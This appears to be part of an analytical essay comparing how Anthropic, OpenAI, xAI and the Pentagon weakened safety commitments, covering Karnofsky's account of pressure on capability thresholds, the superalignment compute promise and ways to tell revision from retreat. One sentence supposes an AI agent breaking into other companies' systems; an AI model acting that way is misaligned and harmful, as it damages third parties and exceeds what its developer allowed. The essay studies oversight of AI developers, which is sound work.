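Karnofsky says that as Anthropic prepared for the next level, its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching it within two years. Everyone knew that declaring a model over the line could be extremely damaging to the company and might do the public little good. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

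This testimony is valuable because companies rarely admit that their rules give them a reason to overlook danger. But it also supports the change Karnofsky wanted, so an auditor should look for confirmation. Drafts of the company's capability assessments would show whether evaluators' early judgements became more reassuring after managers read them.

Some public evidence suggests that the judgements were getting harder. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, which was one of the policy's thresholds. But it added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, since the main requirements were security that Anthropic says it already had and a written case about the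 risk of misalignment, on which it had just published a report. Still, the timing shows that the problem Karnofsky described was no longer hypothetical.

Karnofsky also gives evidence that the old policy worked. Making models resistant to jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical and biological weapons required work from many departments with different priorities. Staff had to install filters, keep their running costs low, and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance without something like the policy. He concludes that promises work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable, and that the goals for the next level were nowhere near achievable.

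### What the critics said

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that such claims were probably partly true, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. A different commenter pointed out that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to gain fortunes when the company went public.

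Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, which he hoped would lead to regulation. That may accurately describe his own thinking, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, notes that he was not at the company when it made the commitments, and that the company had singled out the pause as the notable part. People had good reason to rely on the 2023 text, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

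Others had expected the promise to fail. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits that reduced their returns. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They disliked version 3.0 at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and argued that a company that blames competition for its retreat should campaign harder for regulation.

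Nine months later, Anthropic did delay a release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei (2026) announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed principles for legislation, which partly answers Williams and Freund.

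The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without having firmly promised to. But it applies only to release, whereas the 2023 promise also covered training, and six weeks is short compared with the years-long pause Karnofsky feared. Anthropic chose the length and can end the delay when it likes. Outsiders cannot check whether it ends too early, because Anthropic has published no condition comparable to the old one.

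### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that the team's share had never come close to 20%. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but *Fortune* relied on several other people who knew the team's work.

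OpenAI's promise left room for disagreement about how much computing time it owed and when. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by July 2023. It would then owe 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. But it could have planned to provide most of them in the last year, so a shortage in the first would not prove a breach. And if the company's yearly use had grown to 1,000 units, five units would be only 0.5% of that use, while someone who understood the promise as 20% of all its computing time would expect 200.

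In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This commits a larger share of a growing total, but to a much looser purpose. Safety efforts could include filters for a commercial chatbot, which the company would need anyway. To check the commitment, an auditor would need the computing logs and a list of the projects OpenAI counts as safety work.

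### Explanations and where they fail

**Competition** is Anthropic's own explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition for chips could also explain why OpenAI's team went short of them. But competition explains little about the Pentagon, since no competitor would have benefited if it had kept its civilian harm staff. Companies also sometimes hold back models despite competition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, and Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Both delays were short or soon followed by another model, so competition may shorten delays more than it prevents them.

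**New leadership** is a better explanation for the Pentagon than for the AI companies. The Pentagon's offices stopped most of their harm-reduction work within months of a change of administration. But the plan was already late under the leaders who wrote it, and the civilian casualty policy took more than five years under two administrations. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executives who made the promises were still in charge when the promises weakened. OpenAI's promise lost its main supporters when Sutskever and Leike resigned, but their team had already reported shortages.

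**The lack of a named owner or a clear measure** helps explain gradual neglect. The Pentagon's steering committee took more than two years to name the office responsible for each action, and OpenAI never explained how to calculate its 20%. But Anthropic dropped its promise even though its policy had a designated officer, board reports and detailed thresholds. xAI had a precise limit and released a model above it about a week later. A clear measure helps outsiders notice a broken promise, but it can't stop leaders who have decided to break or change it.

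**Immediate costs and distant benefits** make safety work easy to cut. The Pentagon pays its civilian harm staff now, but the benefit comes in a future war, when some people survive without ever knowing they were saved. Money can't be the whole reason, though, because the Pentagon's $72.8 million estimate for the plan is less than 0.01% of one year's defence budget. Anthropic did the opposite of what this explanation predicts by keeping the safeguards it was already paying for and dropping promises that had not yet become a burden.

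Who bears the harm may matter more. In Afghanistan, civilian casualties led to more attacks on NATO's own troops, and commanders changed their tactics. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems damages its developer's reputation and may lead to a lawsuit. By contrast, the Pentagon's 2025 strikes in Yemen killed people who had little influence in Washington. This pattern matches the difference between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry, but there are far too few cases to treat it as a rule.

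Karnofsky describes the problem of thresholds that reward companies for not finding danger. Civilian harm assessments have a similar problem, because a command that investigates more thoroughly will probably have to acknowledge more deaths. But AI companies do sometimes report bad news about themselves. Anthropic activated Level 3 without proof that it was necessary, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking. Those ratings brought extra safeguards, but neither company had to give up its product. The temptation to avoid finding danger should grow with how much a company stands to lose, which is a good reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the thresholds that would hurt the company most.

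### When a weaker promise can be right

A safety commitment can turn out to be a mistake. Anthropic's security work for Level 3 focused on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from dull, general improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. If he is right, a company could follow its policy exactly and be less secure than if it had worked on other measures. He also thinks that if the public treats every weakened commitment as dishonourable, companies will promise less.

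Governments can also argue that voters may elect leaders with different priorities, and that officials should not be able to bind their successors indefinitely with an internal plan. The Pentagon never measured the effect of its plan on harm, so dropping some of the actions might not have caused any deaths. A new defence secretary could legitimately have reviewed the list, kept the useful actions and explained why the rest were dropped. But Congress had put part of the work into law, and the staff cuts came without any announced decision that anyone could examine.

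Still, a commitment is meant to hold when keeping it becomes unpleasant. If an organisation may drop a promise as soon as its leaders no longer think it wise, outsiders can learn little more from the promise than what the leaders currently intend. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, but outsiders often lack the evidence to do that. They can, however, look at how the organisation made the change.

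### Telling revision from retreat

Four things help distinguish an honest revision from a retreat: whether the organisation gave notice, whether it explained its reasons, what it put in place of the old promise, and how close it was to having to give something up to keep that promise. Advance notice lets people object before a change takes effect. A replacement should serve at least part of the old promise's purpose. Timing matters because people judge a rule more fairly when they do not yet know what they will have to give up to follow it.

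| Change | Notice | Reasons | Replacement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Published the day it took effect | Detailed | Regular risk reports and public goals | Before the costliest thresholds, but as tests for another became less conclusive |
| OpenAI's computing promise | None | None | A looser promise covering the whole company | After the team had reportedly gone short |
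| xAI's limit on lying | No change log | None known | Undefined risk tiers | After one breach and one near miss |
| The Pentagon's civilian harm plan | None | No announced decision | None in force | About seven months before the deadline |

The last three changes look like retreats in every respect. Anthropic's change weakens its pause commitment but improves what the public can read. The company explained its reasons unusually fully but gave outsiders no time to respond. Its 2025 policy required it to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day.

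The replacement has had some substance. METR's reviews of the Risk Reports have given the public information that Anthropic's own reports did not. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees it, the power to request such reviews. The roadmap's record is more mixed. Anthropic met one goal within six weeks, but that was only to launch some research projects. Another goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on 6 October, 87 days early. This goal was testable, although Anthropic judged the result itself. None of these measures obliges the company to stop if the risk is too high, which was the main purpose of the old promise.

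An organisation that knows these tests can learn to pass some of them, since a good communications team can always write a list of reasons. Timing is harder to fake if an auditor can see internal records. Karnofsky says he had wanted the change for about a year, which would mean he wanted it well before the inconclusive tests of February 2026. Dated drafts and emails could confirm that and show whether the company's leaders agreed with him from the start or only once the next threshold was near.
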